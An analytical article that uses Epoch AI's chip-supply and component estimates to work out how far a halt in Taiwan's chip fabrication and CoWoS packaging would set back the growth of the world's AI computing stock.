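# What Epoch AI's chip-supply estimates imply about a Taiwanese production outage and AI timelines

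## How AI chips are made and what depends on Taiwan

AI chips are processors specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its plants in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of those designs. Chmura, an economic consultancy, reports that 94% of US imports of graphics processors (which Nvidia's AI chips developed from) came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

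Epoch AI provides much of the public data for estimating how far a halt in Taiwan's chip output would set AI back. It describes itself in *What is Epoch?* (2025) as a nonprofit research organisation that tries to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with government agencies and with AI companies such as Google.

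Epoch's databases cover how many AI chips companies have sold, what parts went into them and their total computing power. An October 2026 Epoch report by Daniel Carey, listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, models a Taiwan shock directly. Carey traces chips through tables of what industries buy from one another and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. Because this estimate only compares two countries, working out how many months of AI progress would be lost if Taiwanese production halted takes further arithmetic. The results are calculations with Epoch's figures, not Epoch's findings.

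### From design to server

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it, which takes a year or longer for cutting-edge chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The fabrication plant, or "fab", gives the designer information about one of its manufacturing processes, and the designer lays out the circuit specifically for that process. A company therefore can't move production to a different manufacturer by sending it the same files.

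The fab then prints the circuit onto a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this process layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Current AI chips come from the 3 to 5 nanometre generations of this technology, and "leading-edge wafer" here means a wafer from those generations. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350, for example, use the 3 nanometre process, while Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use variants of the 5 nanometre one. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication.

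Machines cut the finished wafer into rectangles called dies. The logic die is the part of an AI chip that calculates, and one wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies. In the model behind Epoch AI's component data, 50% to 85% of advanced-generation dies typically pass testing, and large dies fail more often than small ones.

A logic die also needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips and is the most expensive component of an AI chip, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM and ship the stacks to TSMC. HBM is therefore the one major component that comes largely from outside Taiwan, although Micron also runs memory plants on the island.

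TSMC joins the two in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes CoWoS capacity as a chokepoint. Epoch AI notes that TSMC essentially controls that capacity. Packaging cannot begin until the memory is available. If a package fails, the manufacturer usually loses everything in it, including any working logic die and memory.

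The chip is then mounted on a circuit board, which goes into a server, which goes into a data centre rack. Taiwan also matters at this stage, but other countries do more of the work. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter to the United States* cites a study by the bank Banamex in which Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, with Mexico ahead in the second quarter. The Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are adding capacity in both Mexico and the US, according to Tom's Hardware. Mexico's share probably overstates how independent of Taiwan that route is. Mexico itself bought $28.4 billion worth of servers from Taiwan (S&P Global, 2026), so some of its server exports to the US originated there. Epoch's component data don't cover servers.

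Taiwan's role is therefore largest in the middle of the supply chain, in making logic wafers and packaging chips. Other Taiwanese firms add to TSMC's part in this. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counts more than 300 Taiwanese companies across design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

A chip needs its logic die, its memory and its packaging, and extra supply of one cannot make up for a lack of another. In rough form:

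chips produced = the smallest of (chips' worth of logic dies, chips' worth of HBM, chips' worth of packaging)

Suppose suppliers can provide dies for 120 chips, packaging for 100 and memory for 80. Memory limits output to 80 chips, and adding 40 dies or losing 20 would not change that. But if packaging falls to zero, so does output, however much memory arrives from South Korea.

A Taiwanese outage here means any halt, partial or total, in the island's output of chips and packaging. A small outage might not reduce AI chip output at all if it hits an input that is in surplus at the time. The scarcest input can change. By Epoch's account, it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory. TSMC is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but a fab abroad protects AI chip output only if somebody can also package its dies abroad.

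In Epoch's component model, TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Another Epoch estimate puts fabrication of the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment. So in the first weeks of an outage, buyers would still receive chips that had left Taiwan before it began. Epoch also assumes that, at any given moment, around 70% of Nvidia's unfinished units have already entered packaging, with their memory committed. A sudden halt would strand that memory along with the dies.

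### Measuring computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP.

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's peak. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

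H100-equivalents measure chips' rated speed, which Epoch calls an imperfect proxy. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would miss most of that difference, but the H100-equivalent is still the most practical unit for adding up different chips.

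To turn H100-equivalents into the FLOP of a training run, multiply by time, by speed and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Take a million H100-equivalents running for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation:

1,000,000 × 8,640,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The speed in this example is roughly the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. The peak is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so the total would double if utilisation stayed the same. The 16-bit total is about seven times the largest known training run, which Epoch AI lists as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other runs may have been larger, since the leading developers have published little about the size of their recent ones.

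### Stock, additions and the training of one model

Claims about "AI compute" can refer to at least three quantities, and an outage affects them very differently.

The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in existence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install the chips they buy, so the running stock was smaller, at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two.

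Compute additions are the computing power of the new chips sold in a given period. Epoch AI's estimate of cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to about 20 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so additions that quarter were about 4 million. They have grown quickly since. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch's figure for the growth of new computing capacity, a doubling every nine months or about 2.5-fold growth a year, refers to these quarterly additions rather than to the total stock, which Epoch estimates tripled over 2025.

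Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than either the stock of AI computing capacity or the additions to that stock in recent data. It can grow faster because a single run uses only a small share of the stock. On the assumptions of the worked example, a run the size of Grok 4 would occupy about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or less than 1% of the capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025.

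The rest of the stock does other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year for research and development and the other half to serve users. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

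A developer can also enlarge a training run without buying more chips, by diverting chips from other work or training for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis in which longer runs account for about a third of past growth in training compute, more chips for 40% and better chips for 27%. Epoch AI also puts the share from longer runs since 2018 at about a third, and expects that this source of growth could end around 2027.

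An outage in Taiwan would stop additions to the world's stock of AI chips, except for chips still made elsewhere, but existing chips would keep running. Most of them are far from Taiwan. Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China. Epoch doesn't explicitly subtract retired chips from its sales data, reasoning that hardware generally lasts several years and most of the stock is young. For leading chip designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

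So the world would keep its existing AI systems, and developers could go on training new ones, but the stock of AI computing power would stop growing. Recent additions make up an unusually large share of that stock. If the stock tripled over 2025, about two-thirds of the computing power in existence at the end of that year was less than a year old.

### Kinds of outage

A Bloomberg Economics study, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), describes five possible paths for the Taiwan Strait, from war to rapprochement. It estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. Scenarios like these are grouped by their politics, but for AI chip supply it is more useful to group them by whether the factories still work, whether goods can get in and out, and how long any disruption lasts.

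In the mildest case, inputs become more expensive. Chmura describes a threat of energy and helium shortages in Taiwan in 2026, with higher costs for American buyers as one risk. Higher costs alone would probably have little effect on the number of AI chips made. Epoch estimates that the components of an Nvidia H200 cost about $3,480, while the closely related H100 sold for about $34,000 on release. If the component bill doubled and Nvidia passed all of it on, the price would rise by about a tenth, and large buyers already want more chips than they can get. This calculation combines Epoch figures for two different chips, so it gives only a rough proportion. A physical shortage is worse than a price rise, because a fab that runs out of power or helium has to cut production whatever it is willing to pay.

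A temporary blockade would leave the factories intact but stop ships and aircraft from reaching them. TSMC might keep making wafers for a while with the materials and fuel on the island, but packaging would stop once the HBM on hand ran out. Some chips would be delayed rather than lost, because TSMC could finish the partly made units after the blockade lifted. If a power failure had ruined the wafers in production, TSMC would have to start again from bare silicon. Going by Epoch's 16-week figure, a three-month blockade could then interrupt deliveries of new chips for about seven months.

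After a lasting loss of the factories, production could not simply restart. Other plants would have to replace the output, and they would need EUV machines from the same single supplier, matching packaging lines, and chip designs reworked for their own processes. Until then, additions to the stock of AI chips would be limited to what the rest of the world could produce, and the stock would fall further behind its earlier trend each month.

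## Epoch AI's supply estimates from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which contained its first detailed projection of AI chip supply. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch examined four factors that might stop that growth before the end of the decade: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up inside a training run as models get larger.

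Newer data have superseded several of the 2024 figures. The projection is still useful here because it estimates both how many chips the largest training runs would need and how many the world could make. Comparing the two shows how much of the chip supply could have been lost before anyone had to train a smaller model.

### The 2024 chip model

Epoch first estimated how many leading-edge wafers the world would make by 2030. It assumed that production was 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month and would grow by 5% to 20% a year. TSMC's total wafer capacity had grown by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, so there was little reason to expect faster growth. These assumptions gave a total of 10 to 37 million wafers.

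About 20% of those wafers would go to data-centre GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. One wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so that share is enough for roughly 55 to 210 million chips of the H100's size. Epoch also expected new chips to get 44% faster each year, which would make the total in H100-equivalents much larger.

However, the two million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nanometre capacity, so wafers were not limiting production. Epoch therefore based its projection that GPU output would grow by 30% to 100% a year on CoWoS packaging and HBM. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts put HBM growth at 45% to 60%. The model included wafer supply only as a ceiling, which had no significant effect by 2030.

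Epoch then estimated how much of the world's compute stock one developer could use for one training run. It assumed that a single lab would hold 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. The 80% figure assumes that a lab uses as much compute to serve last year's models as it used to train them. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the lab uses four units to train new models for every unit it uses for serving, so training gets four-fifths of the total. Epoch also assumed that a run would last two to nine months.

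At the median, this gave 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The median figures fit together if the run lasts about 130 days, at the H100's 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation:

100,000,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 11.2 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10^29 FLOP

The same work also gives 100 million H100-equivalents as the total the world would need for a smaller run. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab could get at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million in total. The earlier figure of 100 million is the number Epoch thought one lab could devote to the larger run.

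### How much chip supply was spare

Taking all four limits together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would most likely be the first limit. Its median estimate of chip supply would have allowed a run 4.5 times as large, so a little over three quarters of that supply could have been lost before chips replaced power as the limit. This calculation from Epoch's figures assumes that the length of the run and the lab's share of the chips stay the same.

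If GPU output grew by 60% a year and chips became 44% faster each year, computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, even a complete halt in the world's production would have taken about 22 months to leave the stock three quarters below its expected level.

The assumption that labs use 80% of their chips for training looks high in hindsight. Epoch's later estimates for OpenAI suggest that final training runs took less than a quarter of its computing power, although a lab can temporarily move chips into one large run. Epoch also used the 80% figure when it estimated how much power a lab could draw from many data centres at once, so a lower percentage would reduce both the chip and power limits and leave the gap between them about the same.

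The wide ranges in Epoch's estimates matter more. At the low end of the chip estimate, the largest possible training run was 1 × 10^29 FLOP, half of what the trend required, so chips would have been the limit even without an outage. The spare chip supply could also disappear if power turned out to be plentiful. Epoch's power estimates ran from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and the top of that range is more than twice what the median chip supply would allow. Epoch thought power might be easier to expand than chip supply, partly because the energy industry is less concentrated.

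That remark is about as close as Epoch came to discussing an outage. The main text, notes and appendices don't mention Taiwan. In one note, Epoch describes AI chip production as highly concentrated in companies such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, but only to explain why different chip designers would face similar constraints. The range of 20 million to 400 million mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast packaging and memory would expand, and doesn't include a scenario in which existing production stops.

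### What AI chips used in 2025

In 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the components that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, had used. For each component, Epoch divides the amount they used by the total supply. The companies publish neither number directly, so Epoch estimates both from other data.

Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each generation of its process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Other manufacturers make about a tenth of the global total, which is therefore about 445,000.

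TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch takes industry analysts' estimates for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. It measures HBM in dollars. Micron put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch uses the memory companies' reported revenue and market shares to divide those totals between quarters.

To estimate what the four designers used, Epoch begins with the number of chips sold and works backwards through the factory. For logic wafers the formula is:

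wafers used = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Epoch adds unsold chips to the total it derives from sales. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions had earlier left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch also assigns each chip's components to the earlier weeks when factories probably used them.

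Many of these inputs are uncertain, including wafer prices and the share of dies that work. Epoch AI therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times with each input drawn at random from a plausible range. It then gives a range that contains 90% of the results.

In its first results, from early 2026, Epoch AI found that the four designers had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic wafers. The shares are slightly lower in the later version of the data.

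| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers, first estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 87% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% | about 90% |

The supply figures in the table come from the first estimate. Its HBM figure is lower than Micron's $35 billion because Epoch counts HBM from about November 2024 to November 2025, when manufacturers would have bought the memory for chips finished in 2025.

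The change in the logic share probably has little to do with AI chips themselves. Epoch's later quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, more than its first estimate. Both versions imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers, so most of the change comes from the estimate of total supply.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch's. The market research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, against Epoch's 69%. Epoch's quarterly figures for TSMC's shipments of 3 nanometre wafers are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The largest disagreement is over Google's chips. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make them, used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch's figure for Google is 81,000. Broadcom also works on chips for other companies, which may explain part of the gap. For packaging,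 the agreement is weaker evidence that Epoch's estimates are right, because some of the analysts who supplied its capacity figures are also among those it used to check its estimates.

The four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but their share then fell to about 85% as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because Nvidia's newer chips use more of it. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on an H100. US export controls also took most Chinese buyers out of the market, which left more HBM for American designers but didn't prevent a shortage.

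Logic wafers were much easier to get. TSMC's leading-edge factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers could outbid other customers and didn't have to wait for new factories.

In 2025, the world could have lost up to 88% of its leading-edge wafers without reducing AI chip production, but only if packaging and memory supplies were unaffected and AI companies outbid every other customer for the remaining wafers. The wafers going to other customers therefore offered some protection against an accident that damaged a few fabs, but almost none against a halt across Taiwan, which would also stop most CoWoS packaging.

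### Growth compared with the 2024 projection

In 2024, Epoch expected packaging capacity to grow more slowly than it did. The forecast then was that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Growth of 60% a year from there would have brought it to about 54,000 by the end of 2025 and 87,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch now uses figures of 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

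These figures imply that capacity grows about 90% a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, near the top of the 30% to 100% that Epoch had projected for GPU output. But growth is slowing. At the midpoint of each range, capacity grew about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025, and the figure for 2026 implies 43%.

Newer chips often join several logic dies and more memory in one package, so fewer packages fit on each packaging wafer. Computing power is therefore a better test of the 2024 model than the number of wafers. The model's assumptions imply that the computing power of each year's new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is in the upper half of that range.

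The 2024 model was furthest off on the supply of leading-edge wafers. Epoch had assumed growth of 5% to 20% a year, but its later figures add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of over 50%. Some of that increase may come from fuller use of existing factories, since the later figures measure TSMC's shipments, not its capacity. Despite this growth, wafers became scarce in 2026.

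### The shortage of 3 nanometre wafers

The main cause was that AI chip designers moved to the 3 nanometre process at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, use it, as do Amazon's Trainium3 and the newer generations of Google's TPU. The processors and networking chips that surround these AI chips are also moving to 3 nanometres, where they compete with Apple's and Qualcomm's phone chips for production capacity.

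TSMC hadn't built enough capacity for this. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) note in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March, that TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to run its 3 nanometre lines at over 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

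These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch's 12%. Epoch counts only four designers' AI chips, as a share of all wafers from the 3 to 5 nanometre generations. Chiam and colleagues look at 3 nanometre wafers alone and also count the processors and networking chips in AI servers. The rise from 12% to 60% therefore exaggerates how quickly AI's share grew, but AI companies can no longer easily buy more leading-edge wafers.

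Reports from later in the year support this. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put TSMC's 3 nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. That is well above the 133,000 a month that Epoch estimates TSMC shipped, on average, at the end of 2025, but it still didn't meet demand. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the same month that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, Wei still described the gap between supply and demand as large and couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

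New factories won't add supply quickly, because TSMC has to build clean rooms before it can install any machines. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. Its second factory in Arizona should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027. An extra 3 nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

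It is less clear whether packaging is still a bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that CoWoS shortages were easing, partly because TSMC can outsource some of the work and Intel offers an alternative process. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) listed CoWoS among TSMC's shortages. HBM also remains scarce, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to continue through 2027.

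Chips may also now be a tighter limit than power, the reverse of Epoch's 2024 projection. Chiam and colleagues write that the largest cloud companies would spend even more on data centres if they could get the chips, although they still count power and data centre construction among the major constraints. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says he expects ASML, which makes the EUV machines, to be the biggest constraint on compute by 2030, and he doesn't think power will be a problem in the US. Both views come from the same firm, and a chip shortage in 2026 doesn't prove that chips will still be the limit in 2030. But the shortage does mean that the spare supply in Epoch's median projection wouldn't protect against an outage that begins now.

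TSMC already gives AI customers priority, so phone makers would probably absorb much of a small loss of 3 nanometre output. If AI takes 60% of 3 nanometre wafers, TSMC could lose up to 40% of that output and still supply AI companies in full, provided it cut off all its other customers. At the 86% forecast for 2027, it could lose only 14%. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if enough memory and packaging were also available.

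Packaging has no similar cushion, because AI chips already use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. If production halted across Taiwan, AI companies couldn't make up the loss by outbidding phone makers, so their supply would fall almost as soon as the chips already shipped had arrived.

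## How much computing power a halt in Taiwan would cost

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grows about 2.5-fold a year, it will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026 and 125 million by the end of 2027. A halt in Taiwan's chip production at the end of 2026 would put most of the 75 million expected in 2027 at risk. The actual loss would depend mainly on how much factories elsewhere can make and how quickly production recovers.

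Expensive fuel alone probably wouldn't cause a halt like this. After the US and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas. But Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts TSMC's 2024 energy bill at only $3 billion, or under 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, because TSMC's operating margin is over 50% and a tenfold rise would bring energy to at most 30% of revenue.

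Epoch AI also expects Taiwan to ration power to other businesses before it cuts off chip fabs. Chipmakers can probably also outbid other users for helium if they lose supply from the Persian Gulf, which produces about a third of the world's total. Both points assume that ships can still bring gas to the island, which a blockade could prevent.

### Chips already on their way

If the fabs stopped but the packaging lines kept working, TSMC could package the wafers it had already finished, and new chips would keep arriving for about 10 weeks. If packaging stopped too, buyers would get only the chips that had already left Taiwan and whatever chip designers had in stock.

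Nvidia's accounts indicate the size of that stock. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this inventory to data-centre GPUs, so finished GPUs came to between $6.2 billion and $7 billion at cost. Nvidia was using about $13.4 billion of chip components a quarter, so its finished GPUs equalled six or seven weeks of production, or about four weeks without the 700,000 H200s probably meant for China. If Nvidia holds a similar stock at the end of 2026, and little of it is in Taiwan, deliveries might continue for one or two months after a complete halt.

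The gap between Epoch's 10-week and 16-week figures for logic wafers hardly matters when a complete halt begins, because nobody can package the unfinished chips, but it matters more when production restarts. If TSMC had to begin again from bare silicon, the first new chips might not reach buyers for four months.

Data centres take three to six months to install new chips, so the computing power in use would keep growing for that long after deliveries stopped. This would delay the shortfall but not reduce it.

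### What factories elsewhere could make

The surviving share is the fraction of AI chip output that would continue without Taiwan. Logic wafers look like the easiest component to replace, at least on 2025 figures. TSMC's share of about 90% leaves about 10% for manufacturers such as Samsung and Intel. With a world supply of about 3.35 million leading-edge wafers, of which AI chips used about 12%, the comparison is:

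wafers from other manufacturers: 10% × 3.35 million ≈ 0.33 million

wafers used for AI chips: 12% × 3.35 million ≈ 0.40 million

Epoch's figures therefore imply that other manufacturers made over 80% as many leading-edge wafers as AI chips needed, though both quantities are uncertain. Epoch puts TSMC's share at 85% to 95%, so other manufacturers could have made anywhere from 170,000 to 500,000 wafers. An outside projection in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* put AI's use that year at 688,000 wafers, only about half of which other manufacturers could have covered.

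The comparison looks much worse for 2026. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers, and TSMC's reported capacity in the second quarter was enough for about 2 million of these a year. AI's share would be about 1.2 million wafers, three times Epoch's 2025 figure. Some of the increase comes from counting the processors and networking chips in AI servers, but demand for AI chips themselves has also grown quickly. Shipments of Google's TPUs, for example, rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. An outside supply of 0.33 million wafers would cover little more than a quarter of the 1.2 million.

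Those outside wafers also have buyers already. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) describes leading-edge capacity as tight at other manufacturers as well as at TSMC. Even if AI companies outbid the other buyers, they would have to redesign their chips for Samsung's or Intel's processes, which could take a year or longer, so the two companies would probably supply few additional AI chips in the first year.

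TSMC's Arizona plant could help sooner, since it belongs to the same company and chips would need less redesign to be made there. Epoch doesn't separate Arizona from the rest of TSMC's output, so its data can't show how much production would continue there. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start volume production six to nine months into this outage, but it may need engineers and parts from Taiwan to do so.

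Packaging is harder to replace. To keep 10% of AI chip production going, companies would need to package the equivalent of 9,000 to 11,000 wafers a month outside Taiwan, a tenth of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 was only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. Keeping 25% going would take about 25,000 a month, which TSMC didn't reach until 2024. Intel's alternative process could supply part of this capacity, but again only for chips that designers had adapted to it.

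Memory would be the least serious constraint. Most of the HBM made in South Korea could not be used while packaging was down, so the 2026 memory shortage would become a surplus unless the cause of the outage also disrupted South Korea.

Huawei has its own supply chain in China, so some of its production would continue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in the first three quarters of 2024. That was about 4% of the world total, counting all the designers in Epoch's table, and Huawei's share fell from 5% to 3% over the period as the others grew. More recent evidence also suggests a small share, since only about 10% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 is in China, including imported chips. American labs would get little or none of Huawei's output, so the surviving share available to them would be lower than the world figure.

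The amount of computing power lost would also depend on the cause of the outage. In a war over Taiwan, China could stop exporting materials that fabs in other countries need, while an earthquake that destroyed the same Taiwanese factories wouldn't interrupt those exports. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies over 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy and about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that self-sufficiency in chips isn't realistic for the US.

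Together, these figures suggest a surviving share between zero and 10% in the first year. A 25% share would require a lot of new packaging capacity and successful redesigns, so it is better treated as an optimistic case for later years.

### How far behind the stock would fall

Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, so 2.5 is a reasonable approximation of the yearly growth in both the stock and the additions to it.

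Set the stock at 1 when deliveries stop. Without an outage, it would be 2.5^t after t years, which means that new chips would have added 2.5^t − 1. If a share s of those additions survives, the stock is instead:

K = 1 + s(2.5^t − 1)

The compute lag is how far behind its earlier trend this leaves the stock. The trend would have reached K after ln K / ln 2.5 years, so:

compute lag = t − ln K / ln 2.5

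For example, if 10% of additions survive for one year, K is 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15. The trend would have reached 1.15 in about 0.15 years, or two months, so the stock is 10 months behind.

| Time since deliveries stopped | Lag if nothing survives | Lag if 10% survives | Lag if 25% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 18 months | 13 months |
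| 3 years | 36 months | 24 months | 16 months |

Only the growth rate in this table comes from Epoch. The lags are calculated from that rate, on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at 2.5-fold a year.

Expressing the loss of computing power as a lag in months can make it seem smaller than it is. After three years with no production, the stock would be about 6% of what it would have been on trend. If 25% of the additions expected on trend were still made, it would be 30%.

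The columns for 10% and 25% are also more optimistic than they look. In both, the surviving share is a fraction of a trend that keeps rising, so factories outside Taiwan would have to increase their output 2.5-fold every year. By the third year, they would produce about 1.6 times the world's 2026 total of computing power in the 10% case and almost four times that total in the 25% case.

If the surviving 10% stays at its initial level instead, the lag after three years is about 33 months. Better designs would probably add some growth even if the number of chips didn't change. In its 2024 projection, Epoch assumed that chips get 44% faster each year, and at that rate the lag would be about 31 months. For a lasting loss of Taiwan's factories, these figures seem more realistic than the 24 months in the table.

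### Rebuilding and restarting

New or upgraded factories would do little to reduce the lag within three years. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, largely because ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits. Governments could speed up the permits in an emergency, but they could do little to shorten the wait for ASML's machines. If chip production stopped entirely for two years and upgraded factories then supplied 10% of the trend, the lag after three years would be 27 months.

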